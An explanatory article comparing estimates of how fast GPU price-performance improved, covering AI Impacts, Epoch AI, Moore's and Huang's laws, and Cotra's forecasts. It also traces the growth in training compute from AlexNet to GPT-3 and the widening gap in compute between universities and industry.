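AI Impacts also warned of a bias in its own work. It had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so it had probably missed any that gave believable results.

In 2018, the Median Group, a research organisation, estimated a much shorter doubling time of 1.5 years from data on 223 Nvidia and AMD cards. This figure deserves little weight, because Epoch AI later found problems in the group's estimates, which the group corrected, and could not confirm the source of its FLOP/s figures for cards from before 2006, when makers rarely published such figures.

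### Street prices, 2011 to 2020

In 2020, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts returned to the question with far more data, using 38,138 prices for 352 cards from March 2011 to January 2020. The prices came from PassMark, which seems to have collected them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Bergal converted them to 2019 dollars and divided each by the card's peak performance. For every ten-day period, she dropped the cheapest 5% of the data to exclude brief bargains on a few cards, then took the lowest remaining price per GFLOP/s. An exponential curve fitted to these points fell by about 13% a year, a rate at which FP32 arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper in about 17 years.

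The lowest launch price per GFLOP/s fell faster, by about 17% a year between November 2007 and January 2020, a rate equivalent to a tenfold drop in 12.5 years. It reached 3 cents in 2017 and then stopped falling. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a cheaper card, and nobody claimed it.

Street prices probably fell more slowly than launch prices because they were already low when the data began. Cards usually get cheaper after launch, and in early 2011 the lowest street price was about 10 cents per GFLOP/s, compared with 13.5 cents for the lowest launch price. AMD's Radeon HD 5850, for example, had launched at $259 and was selling for $184.90.

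A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For 2011 to 2019, Bergal's launch prices imply a tenfold fall every 13.5 years, or a 4.6-fold fall in nine years. If both series had ended at the same price, street prices would have fallen by:

4.6 × 10 / 13.5 = 3.4-fold in nine years, or tenfold in about 17 years

So early discounts could explain nearly all of the remaining difference. Demand from cryptocurrency miners explains little of it, because the street-price trend up to the end of 2016 gives almost the same figure, 16 years.

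Bergal's 95% confidence interval for the 17-year figure is 16.3 to 18.1 years, which is probably too narrow. A second dataset, with 319,147 prices from price-comparison sites, gives about 12 years alone and 16 years when combined with PassMark's. AI Impacts rightly distrusted the second dataset because it listed sales of one AMD card in 2014, two years before the card came out. Still, the choice of dataset can move the estimate outside the interval.

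Street prices between 2015 and 2020 imply that the price of FP16 performance would fall tenfold in about 10 years. When Bergal counted tensor cores, the estimate dropped to 4.5 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 5 in its summary.

### Epoch AI's 470 cards

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI estimated that FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data with a larger set of 413 cards, then removed duplicates and everything released before 2006. It fitted one line through the remaining 470 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, so a card that sold poorly counted as much as a best-seller.

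Epoch AI also fitted separate lines to three smaller groups:

- **Cards used in machine learning.** For 26 cards that researchers had used to train notable models, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years includes the figure for all cards, so this is weak evidence of a faster trend. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories may simply have started buying better cards.
- **The best value each month.** For the 57 cards that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in the month of their release, it was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).
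- **FP16.** For the 91 cards with both a price and an FP16 figure, it was 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62), not clearly different from FP32.

Before fitting the FP16 trend, Epoch AI discarded figures for 20 cards that were about 60 times slower in FP16 than in FP32, because it suspected errors. At least some of those figures were probably correct, since the GTX 1080 Ti was that slow in FP16. Nobody would have trained a network at that speed, so the figures had little practical meaning, but leaving them out excludes some capable cards from the FP16 trend.

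The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | FP32, best value, launch prices | 3.0–4.8 | 10–16 | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | PassMark benchmark, near-best value, street prices | 3.7 | 12 | 21% |
| Median Group, 2018 | FP32, later corrected | 1.5 | 5.0 | 59% |
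| AI Impacts, 2020 | FP32, best value, launch prices | 3.8 | 12.5 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | FP32, near-best value, street prices | 5.1 | 17 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | FP16, near-best value, street prices | 3.0 | 10 | 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | FP16 with tensor cores, near-best value, street prices | 1.4 | 4.5 | 67% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, all cards | 2.5 | 8.2 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, cards used in machine learning | 2.1 | 6.9 | 40% |
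| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, best value each month | 3.0 | 9.8 | 26% |

Epoch AI's comparison gives 14.7 years for AI Impacts' FP32 trend. AI Impacts did not publish that figure, but it is close to the average of AI Impacts' results for launch and street prices.

### Why the results differ

Price-performance improved more slowly for the best-value cards than for the average card. At Epoch AI's rates, the average card would improve 68-fold in 15 years and the best-value card only 34-fold, so the best-value card's lead over the average would halve. Makers may have released fewer poor-value cards over time, or the mix of cards with known prices may have changed. This difference in rates accounts for part of the gap between Epoch AI's main figure and those of AI Impacts, which looked only at cards with the best or nearly the best value.

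Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from their end dates. The AI Impacts data end in January 2020, after three years without a record low in price per unit of performance and eight months before the RTX 30 series came out. Measured from the GTX 580, the price-performance of Nvidia's gaming cards doubled every 3.4 years up to the RTX 2070 Super of July 2019, but every 2.6 years up to the RTX 3080.

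Start dates also affect the estimates. AI Impacts left out its earliest point, from 2007, because it suspected that cheaper cards from that time were missing from the data and that the steep fall afterwards was not real. Epoch AI's line starts in 2006.

Treating inflation the same way in both studies would widen the gap slightly. AI Impacts' 2020 study used 2019 dollars, whereas Epoch AI's 2022 study mentions no adjustment, so its prices were probably nominal. Without the adjustment, AI Impacts' estimate of the time for a tenfold improvement at launch prices would rise from 12.5 years to about 13.8, further from Epoch AI's 8.2. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), did adjust prices of machine-learning chips for inflation and found a doubling time of 2.1 years, almost the same as in the 2022 study.

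The price used for a GPU can also include a share of the rest of the server. For a chart of leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index instead of the CPI.

Estimates differ most because of the number format they measure, since tensor cores gave a single large gain in the formats they support. From the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 2080 Ti, arithmetic per dollar more than tripled in 18 months for programs that switched to tensor cores, a doubling time of about ten months. From the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 3080, which both had tensor cores, the doubling time was three years.

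A trend fitted to a few years around the switch will therefore look very fast. In the 2023 follow-up, Epoch AI estimated that FP16 on tensor cores is on average eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. An eightfold gain alone amounts to growth of 52% a year over five years, or 23% a year over ten. AI Impacts suggested that FP16 was catching up as designers gave it more of the chip. Epoch AI noted that the tensor-core trend rested on only nine data points.

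At launch prices, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years on average between 2010 and 2020, comparing the GTX 580 in FP32 with the RTX 3080 on tensor cores. This is a better estimate than the 1.4-year figure of what someone training neural networks gained over the decade, although it assumes that their program could use tensor cores fully.

Epoch AI considered any doubling time below 2 years or above 3 years implausible for its data. That range doesn't rule out AI Impacts' estimate of 5.1 years, which applies to a different buyer, one who shopped for discounted cards throughout the decade. AI Impacts thought street prices were closer to what people paid. But its method tracks the lowest price for a given amount of computation, and the card offering that price may be an old one with too little memory for a new network. A researcher who needed a current card probably faced prices closer to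 the launch-price trend, except during shortages.

### Moore's law

People often compare these rates with Moore's law. In 1975, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. He didn't predict speed or price, so price-performance can grow at a different rate even if his prediction holds.

GPU transistor counts grew more slowly than Moore's law during the 2010s. The RTX 3080's chip had 9.4 times as many transistors as the GTX 580's, a doubling every 3.0 years. Epoch AI found almost the same rate, 2.9 years, for 42 chips used in machine learning. Peak FP32 performance doubled faster, every 2.3 years, because designers also got more arithmetic from each transistor.

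The phrase can also refer to the long-run fall in the price of computing. AI Impacts wrote in 2017 that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, and every eight years over the previous 75. Graphics cards in the 2010s appear to have improved much more slowly than the 25-year trend. Epoch AI's estimate of 8.2 years for a tenfold gain is close to the 75-year trend, while AI Impacts' estimate of 12.5 to 17 years is slower. These older trends combine different machines and measures of speed, so small differences from them mean little.

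Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 performance of Nvidia's data-centre cards doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, and conclude that GPU progress has outpaced Moore's law. This compares the speed of a whole card with the number of components on a chip, which is what Moore's law describes. The cards also became much more expensive, so their FP16 performance per dollar doubled more slowly, every two years.

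### Huang's law

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has claimed that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. In the version Epoch AI tested, performance grows 25-fold every five years, which means it doubles every 1.08 years. Over a decade, that would be a 625-fold increase. From the GTX 580 to the RTX 3080, peak performance rose 19-fold in FP32, or 38-fold if the newer card uses its tensor cores.

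Huang's rate does fit some of Nvidia's server cards. From the Tesla C2050 in FP32 to the fastest V100 on its tensor cores, peak performance rose 121-fold in 7.5 years, which is also a doubling every 1.08 years. But this comparison ends right after tensor cores arrived, and the V100 cost about four times as much as the C2050. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.6 years in the same comparison, and every 4.2 years with both cards measured in FP32.

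At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 TFLOP/s on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes number formats. The P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for FP4, a four-bit format, and also assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves, so going from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of about four, and skipping zeros gives another factor of two. Without these, the gain is:

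20,000 / (19 × 4 × 2) ≈ 132-fold in eight years

This is still fast, doubling every 1.1 years, but it includes the one-time gain from tensor cores and the B200's use of two chips in one package. Number formats also can't keep getting shorter, because they need at least one bit. Huang's law fairly describes what Nvidia achieved on its best AI hardware in some periods, but it is a poor guide to performance per dollar.

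### Estimates from 2026

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP32 performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre cards grew by 31% a year between 2007 and 2025, and FP16 performance per dollar by 41%. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for FP32 and every 2.0 years for FP16. The FP32 result is close to the 30% a year in Epoch AI's data on AI hardware, although Del Sozzo and colleagues measured much faster growth in raw performance, at 51% a year compared with Epoch AI's 28%. The launch prices of the data-centre cards also rose by 15% a year, which cancelled most of the difference.

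Two choices raise the growth rates in the 2026 study. For cards without FP16 hardware, the researchers used FP32 performance in place of FP16 performance, so the arrival of FP16 and tensor cores appears as growth in a single series. They justify this by saying that FP16 and FP32 units compete for space on the chip. From 2020 on, they also count tensor core performance in TF32, a less precise 19-bit format, as FP32 performance, so some of the measured FP32 growth comes from the move to lower precision.

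A study by Martin Baily, David Byrne and others used FP32 performance for many classes of Nvidia and AMD cards and estimated that the price of a TFLOP/s fell about 24% a year, which would mean performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. But the same study reports that performance grew 23% a year on average while prices fell 1% a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.2 years. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's range for launch prices.

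Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 uses yet another method. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold by the total buyers spent on them. A chip that few people buy therefore has little effect on the estimate, however good its value.

Epoch AI also uses a different unit of performance, multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion FP16 operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second either way, so the move to shorter numbers does not count as progress in itself. On this measure, the V100's tensor cores score four times as high as its FP32 units, compared with eight times when measured in operations per second.

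The real growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% and means a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data cover only twelve quarters and one major change of chip generation, which is too little to show that the long-run trend has sped up. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth they measured will continue, because lower-precision number formats and multi-chip packages may soon bring smaller gains.

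However, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a doubling about every 1.8 years. Like Huang's comparison, this one starts just before tensor cores arrived.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasters use these rates to estimate when a very large training run will become affordable. The table projects each of three doubling times over the decades forecasters consider.

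| Doubling time | Gain after 20 years | Years until a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,024-fold | 20 |
| 3 years | 102-fold | 30 |
| 5 years | 16-fold | 50 |

The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute such a system would need, mostly from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed.

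Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years from about 2025. She knew this was faster than recent progress, which she estimated as a doubling every 3 to 4 years between about 2008 and 2018. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a one-time gain from chips designed for deep learning, and later help from new technologies such as optical computing. She called her hardware forecasts the estimates in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

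The starting level can matter as much as the growth rate. In 2022, Cotra revised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy. Newer GPUs were two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together, these changes multiply the estimate by 6 to 14, which equals six to nine years of progress at her assumed rate.

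Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected much slower progress. The median forecasts of its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Over 25 years, that is a 68-fold improvement, compared with 1,024-fold at Cotra's rate. Part of the difference arose because the tournament question asked about the retail price of a chip at release, while Cotra had included gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats. Some forecasters had also relied on old data and predicted future prices above those already available.

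When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median figures for hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, compared with 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report and 2040 in her 2022 update. The largest single cause of the later date was slower forecast growth in spending, rather than hardware prices.

A simplified version of the model shows why hardware can matter less than the 20-year table suggests. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 times as much compute as anyone can afford today, which is about ten doublings. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the compute needed every 3 years, and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the wait is:

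10 / (1/2.5 + 1/3 + 1/2.5) = 8.8 years

Halving the rate of hardware progress, so that price-performance doubles only every 5 years, lengthens the wait by about two years, to 10.7 years. The increase is this small because the other two factors account for most of the progress. Hardware matters more over longer periods because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

Cotra's model treats the rate of hardware progress as fixed. In Tom Davidson's later model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the rate depends on how much companies spend on hardware research. There, spending rises as advanced AI gets closer and chips improve faster as a result, so a trend measured in the 2010s would understate later progress.

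*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, found that she was close on hardware prices and spending, and that her largest error was in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year, or threefold. By comparison, price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years improves by 32% a year.

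## 2012 to 2020: training runs outgrow a researcher's own cards

Between AlexNet in 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 600,000-fold. The FP32 arithmetic that graphics cards delivered per dollar grew only 10- to 20-fold over the decade, so most of the growth in training compute came from companies using far more cards and spending far more money. Between 2012 and 2020, the cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy fell from about $14 to a few cents.

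### Two estimates of the growth rate

In *AI and compute*, OpenAI estimated that the training compute of well-known systems grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and finds that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year, which is slower than the more than elevenfold growth implied by OpenAI's figure.

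The two studies disagree mainly because they cover different years. Between AlexNet and the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Growth then slowed. GPT-3 came out more than two years after AlphaGo Zero and took only about 1.5 times as much compute to train.

Sevilla and colleagues think two trends are mixed together here. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable systems of the time. Compute for these models doubled about every 10 months, while compute for the rest kept doubling about every six. They picked out the large models by eye and set a numerical threshold afterwards, so they are not confident in this division.

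Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, from its own trend. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. A doubling time of six months is therefore the better figure for the decade as a whole.

### From AlexNet to GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each weight takes part in about one multiply-add per token. Counting two operations per multiply-add, and three times the forward pass for training, as for AlexNet, gives:

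175 billion × 2 × 3 × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the ratio is about 600,000, or 19.2 doublings. A 10- to 20-fold gain in price-performance accounts for 3.3 to 4.3 of those doublings, about a fifth of the total.

Even this overstates what cheaper FP32 arithmetic contributed. The RTX 3080, which accounts for much of the decade's gain, went on sale after GPT-3 came out. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 server cards, which cost roughly $10,000 each and delivered about 1.6 FP32 GFLOP/s per dollar, compared with 2.7 for Krizhevsky's gaming cards. With tensor cores, the V100 delivered about 12.5 GFLOP/s per dollar, nearly five times the figure for Krizhevsky's cards.

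The table splits the growth into its parts. Utilisation in GPT-3's training is assumed to be the same as OpenAI's assumed figure for AlexNet, and the number of card-days is calculated from the other figures.

| | AlexNet | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak per card (TFLOP/s) | 1.58 | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Further gain from FP16 tensor cores | None | 8-fold | 8.0 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 33% (assumed) | 1 |
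| Card-days | 11 | 84,000 | 7,700 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^23 | 600,000 |

OpenAI could have reached 84,000 card-days by running 1,000 cards for 12 weeks or 10,000 cards for just over a week. At 20% utilisation, the training would have taken about 139,000 card-days.

Each V100 also cost about 17 times as much as one of Krizhevsky's cards. The total price of the cards multiplied by the days of use rose 130,000-fold, while arithmetic per dollar rose nearly fivefold.

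Comparing the cost of the runs leads to a similar result. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, which assumes cloud rental prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that rental prices give costs about twice as high as adding up electricity and hardware wear. Halving the GPT-3 estimate to adjust for this gives $2.3 million, about 160,000 times AlexNet's $14. This implies that a dollar spent on training bought about four times as much compute in 2020 as in 2012.

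### More cards per run

The hardware that OpenAI lists for several well-known projects shows how quickly runs outgrew a single computer.

| Project | Cards | Days | Card-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GTX 580s | 5.5 | 11 |
| Sequence-to-sequence translation, 2014 | 8 K20s | 10 | 80 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition), 2015 | 16 Titan Xs | 5 | 80 |
| Xception (image recognition), 2016 | 60 K80s | 30 | 1,800 |
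| Neural architecture search, 2016 | 800 K40s | 28 | 22,400 |

In the last project, a program at Google trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Two K40s would have needed about 30 years to train them all. The search was easy to spread over many cards because different cards could train different networks.

Buying more cards was not enough, because training one network on many cards is harder than training it on one. OpenAI notes that adding cards brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016. Larger batches and faster connections between chips later made it practical to use more cards. Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta was using 16,384 GPUs for one model by 2024.

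Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute for the ten largest models at any given time to the use of more chips. Utilisation rose by about 10% a year in the 22 models with data, which would account for about 7% of the growth. Training runs also became longer, by a factor of about 1.2 a year according to Cottier and colleagues.

### Matching AlexNet for a few cents

A researcher who only wanted AlexNet's accuracy needed less compute every year. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and counted the operations each needed. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. This reduced the total compute 44-fold, equivalent to halving it every 16 months.

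The exact figure depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the learning rate more smoothly for the newer networks but not for AlexNet. This often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient as they otherwise would have. On the other hand, they left out gains from lower precision and faster GPU code.

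Better algorithms and cheaper cards multiply each other's effect. With a 44-fold reduction, AlexNet's accuracy takes about 1.0 × 10^16 FLOP. At the 31% utilisation that Krizhevsky achieved, one RTX 3080 could do this in:

1.05 × 10^16 / (29.8 trillion × 0.31) ≈ 1,130 seconds, or 19 minutes

On the same assumptions about card life and electricity prices as for AlexNet, running the card costs about 6.5 cents an hour.

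| Network and hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on two GTX 580s | 5.5 days | $14 |
| AlexNet on one RTX 3080 | 14 hours | $0.90 |
| EfficientNet on one RTX 3080, 31% utilisation | 19 minutes | $0.02 |
| EfficientNet on one RTX 3080, 10% utilisation | 1 hour | $0.06 |

The last row is probably more realistic, because finishing in 19 minutes would require the computer to prepare more than 4,000 photographs per second, which would strain an ordinary CPU. The cost still falls more than 200-fold, and better algorithms contribute more to the fall than cheaper hardware does. The money needed to start fell much less, from about $1,180 for Krizhevsky's two cards to $699 for one RTX 3080.

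Large laboratories also benefited from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithms had become 25 times as efficient by 2018. They multiplied this by OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in training compute, which gave the largest experiments 7.5 million times as much effective compute as in 2012. They considered this figure more speculative than their AlexNet result because efficiency may have improved at different rates on other tasks. In machine translation, for example, the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years.

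### What still fitted on eight cards

Some of the decade's most influential research needed little compute. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. OpenAI estimates that training the paper's model took about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight GTX 1080 Tis running at a third of their peak speed could have trained it in about three days. Microsoft's 152-layer network of 2015 took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly eight days on eight Titan Xs.

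Earlier examples were even smaller. Training the networks in the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones, took at most about as much compute as training AlexNet. These figures cover only the reported training runs, not the failed attempts before them.

Other projects were far out of reach:

- **RoBERTa (2019).** This language model took 1,000 GPUs for a day. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated from timed training steps that eight RTX 3090s would need 170 days, even with well-optimised code.
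- **AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaStar (2019).** Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million and $12 million for these game-playing systems.
- **GPT-3 (2020).** In FP16, its weights take up 350 GB, while eight RTX 3090s have 192 GB of memory in total. Even if the model had fitted, training it would have taken about 50 years at a third of the cards' tensor-core peak.

A student could therefore still invent a new kind of network on a few cards, but testing it at the largest scale increasingly required a company's budget.

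### Universities and companies

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied who published AI research before and after AlexNet. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI. They used the other 47 to estimate how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, then compared these estimates with the actual numbers.

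| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The effect on technology companies was small at first but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Companies of all kinds published about 41 more joint papers with universities per conference each year, but only eight more on their own. A joint paper counts once for each group involved. When Ahmed and Wahed instead divided the credit among authors, universities ranked 51–200 also lost ground.

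The method passed two checks. The researchers found no effect when they pretended that the change had happened in 2009, and none at software engineering conferences.

Showing that computing power caused the change is harder, because companies were also hiring professors and had large private datasets. Ahmed and Wahed found that companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often in their abstracts, which fits their explanation. But their direct test uses one compute figure per year for the whole field, so it cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of anything else that grew in the same years.

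*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) selected, from about 650 notable models, the top quarter by training compute relative to others of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only industry researchers produced 81%.

Counting models as notable because they are widely used could exaggerate this shift, since companies find it easier to get a model into wide use. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that were notable only for their use and kept those that set a performance record, had historical importance or received many citations.

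Differences in ordinary projects were smaller. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Some industry teams used hardware no more powerful than academics did, but about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities often lack, and that academics study many questions that need little compute.

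### Fine-tuning and released models

A researcher can avoid the cost of a large training run by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning continues that model's training on a small dataset for a new task and takes far less compute than training from scratch. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

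Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch on large general datasets, and those models had fewer than a billion weights. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower, so many were probably not doing small experiments entirely by choice. Khandelwal's team recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not represent academia as a whole.

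Researchers cannot answer every question with released models. To learn why a model works, they often have to train several versions that differ in one respect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, but more careful comparisons two years later showed that this was too much credit.

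Some of these experiments were still possible on academic hardware. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that optimised code could train it on four A100 server cards in 18 days. Two RTX 3090s, in a machine costing about $4,000, would need 109 days, even though Pythia-1B was far smaller than the leading models. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards, which were much slower, had trained a record-breaking network in less than a week.

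Dependence on companies also limits academics' research, because they can study only the models that companies choose to release or give them access to. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and estimated that all-industry teams were 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to release their code.

### Access and costs in 2025 and 2026

Universities have fallen further behind in training large models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The United Nations University puts industry's share for 2025 at over 90%. Companies also owned about 40% of the computing power in a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to an Epoch AI study quoted by Human Progress.

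University researchers still have useful hardware. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, says shared campus systems typically have a few hundred workstation or server GPUs. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Allen and Taufer warn that such programmes may not reach poorer institutions. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of users of national computing resources were at the most research-intensive universities.

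Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in electricity and wear on the hardware, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

Training costs seem to have grown somewhat more slowly since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that they rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which implies a cost of about $400 million. The earlier trend would have given about $740 million by that date. These estimates are uncertain, partly because companies now disclose less about their training.

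The final training run is only a small part of a leading company's research bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes running models for customers as well as training them.
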